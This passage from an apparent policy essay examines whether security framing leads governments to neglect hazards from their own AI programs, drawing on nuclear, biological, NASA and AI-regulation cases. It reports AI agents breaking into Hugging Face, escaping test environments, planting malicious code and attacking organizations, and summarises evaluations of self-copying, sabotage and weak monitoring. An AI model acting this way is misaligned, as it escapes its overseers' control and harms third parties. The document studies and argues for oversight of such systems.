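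But secrecy alone doesn't explain why the public text is more detailed on foreign threats than on AI autonomy. Knowledge of foreign weapons and hackers depends heavily on spies and intercepted messages, while much of the evidence about misaligned AI comes from published experiments. If agencies had shortened the text mainly to protect sources, the passages on foreign threats should be vaguer than the one on AI autonomy. Commercial secrets could explain part of the difference, since agencies may have promised developers not to reveal test results, but they could still summarize the public research.

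Officials' descriptions of the annexes also emphasize adversaries. Biden's memorandum lists countering adversaries' use of AI as one subject of its annex, and Hegseth's annex contains special initiatives that he wants to accelerate. These descriptions are incomplete, so they don't rule out a section on loss of control, but nobody can cite the annexes as evidence that one exists.

Another objection is that selective quotation can support almost any conclusion. Klare, for example, read Trump's June memorandum as a turn toward caution, while the privacy organization EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Both could cite real passages, since Trump ordered both faster adoption and more testing. Scoring each text by its best passage prevents a hostile reader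 from ignoring the sentences on control, but it can't prevent mistakes about what a sentence means, as the trouble with "alignment" shows.

The choice of texts also matters. Two memoranda, a plan and a strategy are sets of instructions, which rarely include estimates of any kind, so a lack of probabilities alone doesn't show neglect. It is fairer to compare how each text treats different dangers, and that comparison still shows a difference, though a milder one. The Biden administration graded the likelihood of foreign theft but not of accidents, and the White House promised to prevent misuse but only to monitor unforeseen risks. All six texts are American, so determining whether rivalry or something peculiar to Washington is responsible would require documents from other countries, including Britain and China.

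One change in the threat assessments fits the securitization argument badly. Defense One compared the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions and found that AI-generated disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024, had almost disappeared by 2026. Foreign governments, particularly Russia's, are behind much of this activity, so according to the securitization argument it should have stayed in the assessments. It also ranked second among AI threats in the 2026 survey of professionals. Yet the agencies gave it little attention while including the risk of AI autonomy, which requires no enemy. Defense One links the change to the administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation. If that is right, a danger can disappear from an official assessment because the government dislikes the subject, whether or not a foreign rival is involved.

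## Cases where a security framing took in the home-made hazard

Governments have sometimes examined the dangers of their own programs even while they feared a rival. American scientists did so while racing Germany to the atomic bomb, and the Nixon administration did so during the Cold War. More recently, British and Chinese officials have treated loss of control over AI as a security matter. These four cases were selected as exceptions, so they cannot show how often governments do this. They do show that it can happen, and they suggest what makes it possible.

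### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues planning the American bomb that its heat might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago, took it more seriously. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton told Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this happening. Buck quotes him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk the end of mankind. In the invented example of a state deciding whether to race, *s* stood for how bad a home-made catastrophe is compared with domination by the rival, and Compton evidently put it far above 1.

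Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made some of it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would collide and fuse, and the energy they released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. But very hot gas also loses energy, because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation. The fire can spread only if

energy released by fusion > energy lost to radiation

Bethe said in a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, that Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and a colleague showed that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

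Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives their conclusions. They found that energy losses exceed gains at every temperature, so a self-propagating reaction was unlikely however hot the air became. They also found that no bomb then under consideration could produce the necessary temperatures. That would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters, or a ball over 12 meters across, whereas the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about a meter and a half wide. Even with a bomb that large, the electrons would lose still more energy in collisions with light, an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

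The safety margin was wide, but it depended on an assumed rate of fusion between nitrogen nuclei, which nobody had measured. There was no independent check, because the project was secret and only its members could review the calculation. Teller, who had raised the question, also helped write the report. It came out a year after the first test, which took place in July 1945.

Outside review matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. Nearly all the danger then comes from the possible mistake, which outsiders are more likely to find than the people who made it. In this case, later physicists have agreed with the conclusion.

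The Manhattan Project had most of the features that are supposed to produce neglect, including a frightening enemy, extreme haste and secrecy. It still examined the hazard, because the people who noticed it were senior physicists whose colleagues could settle the matter with physics they already knew. It also helped that Konopinski could calculate while everyone else went on building, so *m*, the months of delay in the earlier formula for judging a safety test, was close to zero. Nobody knows what the project's leaders would have done with a worrying answer. The report that Compton was willing to stop comes from a novelist, and he lacked the authority to stop the project alone.

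### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

Soon after he became president in 1969, Richard Nixon ordered the first review of American chemical and biological weapons in more than 15 years. The review took over six months and involved the State and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies, the arms control agency and a committee of scientific advisers.

In October the National Security Council staff reduced the findings to ten pages. The staff described biological agents as relatively unreliable and "relatively uncontrollable", since nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area. They doubted that such weapons had any military use, because an attack would be hard to detect, retaliation would come too late to matter, and in an all-out war nuclear weapons would already have done the killing. Keeping a full capability would also do "unacceptable"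 political damage. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping one.

Nixon gave different reasons in public. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, warned that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. The staff summary does not mention epidemics and treats poor control as a defect in a weapon rather than a danger to Americans. Either Nixon's scientific advisers supplied the wider argument, or his speechwriters thought it would appeal to more people than the argument that the weapons had no military use.

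The same review covered chemical weapons and reached a different result, which makes it unusually informative.

| | Biological weapons | Lethal chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the effects | Poor | Suited to the battlefield |
| Threat from others | "unclear, undefined and undetectable" | Soviet capability in Europe greater than the American |
| Possible military use | None clearly defined | Retaliation in kind |
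| Decision | Renounced entirely | First use renounced, stocks kept |

In the same year, and facing the same rival, the Nixon administration gave up biological weapons, which it saw no use for, and kept chemical weapons, in which it thought the Soviet Union was ahead. In the terms of the racing example, the biological program removed almost no rival risk, because having such weapons would not stop anyone from using them against Americans. Even a small self-inflicted risk was therefore enough to outweigh its benefit. Most American officials expect AI to bring a decisive advantage, so from their point of view AI is probably more like chemical weapons than biological ones.

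The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which formalized the decision, also divided up the remaining work. The director of the CIA was to keep watching other countries' biological programs, the Secretary of Defense was to improve safety at home, and a committee of under secretaries was to review the American program every year and make recommendations to the president. Nixon thus made someone responsible for examining the country's own program, which the American AI directives of 2026 did only in part.

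Nixon also backed the principles of a British draft treaty, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Sears counts the case as a partial success, which is fair because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program after joining. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living nearby.

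### From safety to security in Britain

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study every kind of AI risk. Its goal, as quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, covered risks from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would work more closely with the defence and security agencies, add a team on criminal misuse and stop dealing with bias or freedom of speech.

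Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve people who mean harm. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the Institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of AI. If securitization theory is right, work on accidents and misalignment should have shrunk afterwards.

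It grew instead. The website of the Institute, now known as AISI, lists each post by title, often with a short summary. The following counts cover posts that, judging by these descriptions, are mainly about AI systems that misbehave, evade oversight or escape their limits.

| Period | All posts | On misbehaving or uncontrolled AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 5, 2024 to February 10, 2025 | 25 | 1 |
| March 11, 2025 to October 26, 2026 | 72 | 18 |

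Several of the 18 are open to dispute, but even if a stricter reader accepted only half of them, the share would still be about three times as high as before. The first came less than four weeks after the renaming and described the Institute's approach to "misuse and loss of control". Later ones cover tests of whether models can copy themselves, escape from a sealed test environment or sabotage safety research. By February 2026 the Institute's Alignment Project and its partners had also committed £27 million and chosen their first 60 research projects.

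The new name may not have caused this growth, because AI agents became far more capable over the same period and gave institutes everywhere more misbehavior to study. In August 2026 the Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). A blog is also an imperfect record of an organization's work, some of which is secret. Still, the evidence is clearly against the prediction that the work would shrink.

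Part of the explanation is that the Institute's research program on loss of control and autonomy predated the renaming. The Institute had announced it in August 2024, six months earlier, and kept a specialist technical staff to carry it out. Ministers also did not exclude the subject. In a written statement published by the UK Parliament, they said that the government was alert to today's security risks but "also aware of the risks of tomorrow", and then referred to the *International AI Safety Report*.

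The vocabulary of security may have helped too. Researchers in AI control assume that a model might be working against its users and ask whether they could still stop it. They use "red teams", who play the attacker, and write about models carrying out "supply-chain attacks", which means tampering with software before it reaches its users. A security agency can take up this work without changing how it works, because it can treat the model like an intruder. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* also introduces the Institute's work as a response to "serious security risks". The new name was therefore bad for research on bias, which is hard to describe as an attack, but may not have harmed research on loss of control.

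Britain is an easier case than the United States in one respect. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the leading models that the Institute tests come from American or Chinese companies, so a British official who reports that a model misbehaves is usually describing another country's program. Britain also does not expect to win the race between the United States and China, so its ministers lose less by publishing bad news.

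### Loss of control in Chinese official texts

Chinese regulators have described loss of control in more detail than any of the six American texts. As Reuters reported in *The Straits Times*, a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first, and adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the purpose of the principle was to guard against dangers to human survival. A still later framework warns that AI progress may begin to accelerate itself, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

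In July 2026 Xi Jinping said at a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. That November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (青原) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

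Qing Yuan also calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. A July 2026 commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan's (钟言) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), uses almost the same sentence. The repetition suggests both writers took it from an agreed official line, probably Xi's speech. Neither says which ministry would respond to an emergency or what would count as one.

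Both writers treat humanity as the referent object and reject using the nation instead. Qing Yuan accuses certain countries of turning every AI question into a security question and of using AI as a tool against others, through export controls and exclusive clubs. Here a government's writers criticize securitization almost as a Copenhagen School theorist might, but their target is a rival.

It is less clear whether these texts count the *home-made* hazard. Zhong Yan's main example of lost control is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which Zhong Yan blames on an American approach that neglects safety. Qing Yuan names no Chinese model, although Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a British test environment in August. A reader of either piece could conclude that uncontrolled AI is an American problem. Both texts reach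 step 2 at most on the four-step scale, because they mention a grave danger but do not compare it with the danger of falling behind.

Texts like these influence Chinese policy, but how much is hard to judge from outside. An essay in *Qiushi* shows officials which ideas they can safely repeat, but it does not give any agency a budget or a deadline. The policies Qing Yuan recommends are also milder than the warning. Qing Yuan asks governments to draw red lines but also to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and suggests that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Someone who thought human survival was at stake within a few years would probably not start with these subjects.

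Binding rules are better evidence of priorities. Guo and Zhang found that the most influential terms in Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, meaning those connected to other well-connected terms, were "generated content" and "labelling". Most of the administrative effort was therefore aimed at what chatbots publish. That has begun to change. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and that list "operational loss of control" among the risks. These duties apply to Chinese companies, so they address the home-made hazard more directly than anything in *Qiushi*.

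China's security ministry writes about AI differently from the country's internet regulator. In September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His ministry deals with spies and foreign threats, while the internet regulator supervises domestic companies, and each writes about the danger it is responsible for. This supports the explanation based on mandates and shows that the pattern is not limited to Washington. Rivalry affects the Chinese discussion too. According to Thorbecke, in the same month that American researchers warned of extinction, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as fearmongering and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

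### What made the difference

Four conditions might explain why these governments took account of a hazard they had created. Analysts may have been able to calculate the hazard, experts inside the program may have had the standing to raise it, the harm may have threatened the state itself, or officials may have been able to describe the hazard as an adversary.

| | Atmosphere | Biological weapons | British institute | Chinese texts |
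|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculable | Yes | No | Partly, through tests | No |
| Experts with standing inside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Harm to the state itself | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Describable as an adversary | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Calculation helped at Los Alamos, but it isn't necessary. Nixon's staff had no probability for an epidemic and acted on a general judgement that biological weapons were uncontrollable. The hazard doesn't have to be seen as an adversary either, since nobody imagined that nitrogen or anthrax had intentions. Seeing it as one may matter more for AI, where the other conditions are weaker. In most of the cases the hazard threatened the state itself, but that can't be enough for a security framing to include it, because a severe loss of AI control would also harm the United States, and the American texts still contain no estimate of that risk.

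Experts with standing are the most promising of the four. Compton could speak directly to Oppenheimer, scientific advisers contributed to Nixon's review, and the British institute employs its own researchers and publishes their results. The nearest American equivalent for AI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much technical experts influenced China's frameworks of 2024 and 2025, though the frameworks' detailed scenarios read as if people who knew the research had helped write them.

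The table leaves out a simpler explanation, which is that in all four cases the government could count the hazard without giving up anything it believed it needed to beat a rival. Konopinski's work delayed nothing, the biological weapons had no clear use, Britain was mostly testing other countries' models, and *Qiushi* did not ask any Chinese company to stop. The cases disprove the claim that security language makes a home-made hazard invisible, but they do not test whether a government would act on one if that meant a large sacrifice. The closest test is chemical weapons, and the Nixon administration kept its stocks of those.

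### Positive linkage

If governments take their own hazards seriously mainly when doing so requires little sacrifice, it makes sense to look for precautions they would want anyway. The "positive linkage" argument is that some measures adopted for national advantage also lower the risk everyone shares. The usual example is securing model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, so a government guards them to protect its lead. This also reduces the number of people who could misuse the model or remove its safeguards, and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to an outside computer.

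The earlier formula shows why this is attractive. Let *b* be the number of percentage points by which a measure lowers the danger from the rival, in addition to the *a* points it takes off the self-inflicted risk. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the measure is worthwhile when

*a* + *b* > *m* × *r*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security takes three months to put in place and that each month of delay raises the rival's chance of dominating by 0.4 points, or 1.2 points in total. If the security also lowers the danger from theft by 1.5 points, a government should adopt it even if its analysts have entered zero for *a*. The home-made hazard then falls although nobody has assessed it. Positive linkage therefore does not require officials to change their minds about what threatens the country.

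Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons worked in much the same way. The weapons were cheap, and his staff thought almost any industrial country could make them. A state with a large nuclear arsenal gains little from such weapons and could lose a lot if they spread. Renouncing them served the national interest and also made the world somewhat safer, whichever Nixon cared about more.

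Rivals can benefit from each other's work too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. The episode also points to a conflict between restricting models and sharing their benefits, since GLM-5.2 was useful partly because its developer had not restricted access to it.

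Positive linkage covers only precautions for which *b* is large. This excludes most tests for misalignment, because they do nothing to stop spies. Some security measures could also increase the hazard. Strict secrecy keeps out independent reviewers who might find a mistake, as it did at Los Alamos, and a longer lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. Protection against thieves is also less effective at containing a model that its developer already uses to write code and run its servers, because the model has legitimate access to much of what a thief would have to break into.

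## Institutional designs that bring the home-made hazard back in

Positive linkage leaves out most tests for misalignment. A government is likely to run them only if someone is responsible for estimating the danger from its own AI program and can report a high estimate without being fired. Governments have tried several ways of creating such a position, mostly in nuclear power, spaceflight and intelligence, and some of these now have counterparts for AI.

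### Separating promotion from safety

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and decided whether civilian reactors were safe. An agency with all three jobs has a reason to keep its estimates of the hazard low, because high estimates interfere with its other work. The Commission first tried to solve this internally by giving its safety staff a separate director in 1961 and moving them to a different site in 1963. Critics still distrusted the arrangement, and in 1973 the Commission itself asked for a legal split. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January, according to the official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the other agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research,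 promotion and weapons.

The split addressed the division of work among offices by letting the NRC's staff concentrate on the hazard and leave promotion to others. It also shows that a government can create a safety regulator during an emergency. Congress passed the law a year after the Arab oil embargo began, when the government badly wanted more domestic energy. The law also gathered scattered energy research into one agency to speed up the work, which gave the promoters a reason to accept it.

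Japan's experience suggests that it helps to separate the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan set up an independent authority in 2012. Separation does not guarantee safety, however. The United States had already separated the two roles when a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979.

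Congress left the part of the American nuclear program that served the rivalry with Moscow outside the regulator's authority. According to NRC's *Governing Legislation*, the regulator does not oversee defense facilities. The Department of Energy therefore went on supervising its own weapons plants. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats near Denver, and its operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had by then created a safety board for the weapons plants, but it can only make recommendations.

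Emergency pressure has since created a gap in civilian nuclear regulation too. In May 2025, four months after declaring a national energy emergency, President Trump ordered new reactors at military bases and Energy Department sites, partly to power AI data centers. The Army and the Energy Department were to approve these reactors themselves, without an NRC license, so the department that wanted the electricity would again decide whether the reactor was safe.

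The Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI and also houses CAISI, the office that assesses new models. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission of 1961, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse to license a reactor, CAISI cannot refuse a developer permission to proceed. Congress would have to pass a law to give it that power.

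### Who may grant a waiver

A safety rule gives little protection if the people in a hurry can suspend it. In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They were also working to a deadline, since NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. Haste can therefore weaken safety even when an agency has no rival comparable to the Soviet program NASA faced in the 1960s.

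After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, an inquiry criticized NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found overconfident managers who relied on cumbersome regulations at the expense of basic safety, although it had expected to find a vigorous safety organization.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also run the hazard analysis, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason in a remark reported by Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding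 its own margins."

NASA created an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and reviews. An outside task group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. *Discovery* flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam, so NASA stopped flights again.

The following year NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching until engineers had dealt with a remaining foam problem. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station and that waiting would tighten the schedule for later flights. The shuttle returned safely, which doesn't prove him right, since many flights before *Columbia* had returned safely too. But the objection reached the decision-maker, and he had to explain why he rejected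 it.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does nearly the opposite of what the Board recommended. Its Barrier Removal Board exists to waive internal requirements and speed things up. Some of its waivers may be right. But the offices that want a waiver will tell members a great deal about *m*, the months a test takes, and under the strategy members are supposed to assume that delay is dangerous. Members also need an estimate of *a*, the risk the test removes. Testers could sign and submit that estimate before each vote.

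Copying the *Columbia* proposal exactly would create the opposite problem. An office with no responsibility for schedule has no reason to consider *r*, the risk that each month of delay adds, so in a close race it might insist on a test whose delay did more harm than the test prevented. A better design would have the independent office estimate *a* and a senior official compare it with the risk added by waiting and give reasons for the decision, as Griffin did.

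### Organized dissent

An office with the right mandate can still suffer from groupthink. A simple remedy is to assign someone to argue against the majority. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticized an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. A more elaborate method, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, showed no clear advantage over the expert's advice. The tasks were mostly business problems, where a wrong answer had little consequence for the participants.

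In experiments published in 2001 by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups that faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups that faced an assigned devil's advocate. A devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. A government that wants someone to argue that its own AI program is dangerous should therefore choose a person who actually worries about it. Some of the security professionals surveyed in 2026 would probably qualify.

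Sincere dissent can also make estimates worse, and the Team B exercise is the best-known example. In 1976 critics of the CIA thought it was underestimating the Soviet Union. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outsiders examine the secret evidence and write competing estimates. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, whose members were already pessimistic about Soviet intentions. They concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

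Some of Team B's reasoning would fail Kaufmann's tests for threat inflation. The team found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, yet suggested they might have deployed one without anyone noticing. It also forecast about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had about 235.

Team B members dissented as asked, but only about the rival. Nobody had asked whether an accident with American nuclear forces might endanger Americans. A similar panel on Chinese AI would probably raise the government's estimate of *r* and never discuss *a*. A better assignment could use the psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem" technique, in which members of a group imagine, before committing to a plan, that it has already failed and explain why. Officials could assume that an American AI system had escaped control in 2028 and write an account of how it happened.

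Leaders can also get used to dissent. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a permanent unit to challenge prevailing views, yet it was surprised again when Hamas attacked in October 2023. In a real emergency, a leader with a weekend to decide may leave the dissenter out of the meeting. Putting objections in writing and keeping them with the decision makes it harder to exclude the dissenter unnoticed.

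### A duty to assess one's own program

Some governments have required sponsors of dangerous projects to assess them before starting. On December 14, 1977, President Carter's administration issued PD/NSC-25, a directive that the Jimmy Carter Library and Museum lists as covering experiments that might do large-scale environmental harm and the launch of nuclear systems into space. The directive replaced an order that President Kennedy had signed in 1963, after an American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites.

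Under the directive, the head of an agency planning such an experiment had to send the president's science adviser an evaluation of its importance and possible effects. The duty applied if the agency could reasonably expect people to allege major harm, even if its own experts were confident the allegations were wrong. The rule is clever because officials who believe their program is safe cannot use that belief to avoid the review.

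The procedure for space launches was stricter. Some spacecraft carry plutonium for power, and a failed launch could scatter it. Experts from several agencies reviewed the sponsor's safety analysis, and the White House had to approve the launch. In 2019 the first Trump administration replaced this procedure with one that includes numerical targets, such as a chance of no more than one in 100,000 that a launch accident exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation. American officials thus already estimate the risk of a self-inflicted accident in advance, in a field tied to national prestige. Unlike AI assessors, they can draw on decades of rocket failures.

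PD/NSC-25 covers experiments by federal agencies, so it does little for AI while private companies train the leading models. It would matter more if Washington began a Manhattan Project for AI and officials counted a training run as the kind of experiment the directive covers.

Congress took a broader approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It told the Department of Homeland Security, which was not trying to win an AI race, and the department's Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks. The assessment must cover accidental as well as intentional threats from new technology, along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, and include expert estimates of the risks' likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years.

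RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. Its researchers thought the risk from AI was likely to grow over the following decade, and they treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse. They did not give it a probability comparable to those that scientists can calculate for asteroid impacts from physical records. They also did not compare racing with a slower pace, because Congress had asked about hazards, not policy choices.

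The other weakness is the schedule, which calls for a new assessment every ten years. President Biden signed the law three weeks after ChatGPT was released. If the government waited until the 2030s for the next assessment, it would until then be relying on an account of AI written before agents could do a day's skilled work.

### A one-page net assessment

A net assessment could supply the missing comparison if it counted the danger from American programs, which the AI Action Plan's comparisons of AI adoption leave out. The Pentagon opened an office for net assessment in 1973. In March 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered it closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

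The page below shows what it might produce. The figures come from the invented background example, in which the two outcomes cannot both happen and are equally bad.

| | Racing | Slower pace | Who makes the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival dominates | 10% | 18% | Intelligence agencies |
| Catastrophe from the state's own program | 15% | 4% | Technical testers, using developers' data |
| Either outcome | 25% | 22% | The office that prepares the page |

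| Entry | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Safer policy | Slower pace, by 3 points |
| Any one of these changes would make racing safer | Rival risk under the slower pace above 21%; own-program risk under racing below 12%; a home-made catastrophe less than about 0.73 times as bad as domination |
| Basis for the own-program estimate | Limited capabilities, safeguards or good alignment |
| Dissent | Different figures from any agency, with reasons |
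| Evidence not seen | Results that developers or other agencies withheld |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if developers build a much more capable model |

The row on changes is the most useful one for a leader who distrusts the numbers. Nobody can defend a figure of exactly 15% for racing's own-program risk, but an official who thinks it too high only has to decide whether the true risk is below 12%. Racing also carries a 10% risk from the rival, so its total matches the slower pace's 22% when its own-program risk is 12%. The slower pace's total matches racing's 25% when the rival's chance reaches 21%. A real page would give ranges, and if they crossed these thresholds, the evidence would not settle the choice. It would also need a row for an accident in the rival's program if American racing made one more likely.

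A page like this can also give a bad estimate false authority. Officials who exaggerate their control over their own program will enter numbers that are too low, and a leader who has already promised to win may tell them to do so. The office should therefore collect the estimates before it knows which policy the leader prefers, and keep them so that later officials can see who was right. Neither precaution would stop a determined leader from changing the figures, but a later inquiry could see that someone had changed them.

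### Outside checks on developers

The testers in this table would depend on the developers for much of their evidence. California tried to reduce that dependence with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. These summaries partly fill a gap in the federal directives of June 2026, which do not require testing of such models.

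The public can't read these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The state may pass incident reports to federal officials but does not have to. Congress could also override the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Yet in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei listed Anthropic's support for SB 53 among the costly steps the company had taken for safety.

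The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose AI and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The first test of these powers concerns the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident of summer 2026, in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the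 companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The EU may lack jurisdiction over incidents that occurred during testing. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, much as American legislators had earlier kept weapons plants outside the NRC's jurisdiction.

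A foreign regulator has a clear advantage in that its officials aren't responsible for keeping America ahead of China and don't answer to a president who has promised to win. But for the same reason, Washington can dismiss their findings as an attempt to hold American companies back, much as Beijing dismissed some American warnings about AI.

### What a finding of low risk rests on

Private evaluators have come closest to estimating the hazard itself. In October 2026 the most prominent of them, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly. Others concern how well aligned the models are and whether safeguards would limit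 the damage.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

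The basis of the judgement matters because capabilities are growing quickly. The risk can be written roughly as

risk = P(harmful tendency) × P(capable, given the tendency) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three factors are 20%, 1% and 50%, which makes the risk 0.1%. If a new model raises the middle factor to 50%, the risk becomes 5%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. An official still relying on the first "low risk" result would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50. Two assessments of "low risk" can therefore justify different policies, and the one that rests on limited capabilities needs an early expiry date.

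In a review of Anthropic's case about sabotage, METR (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold works better if someone other than the developer decides when a model has crossed it.

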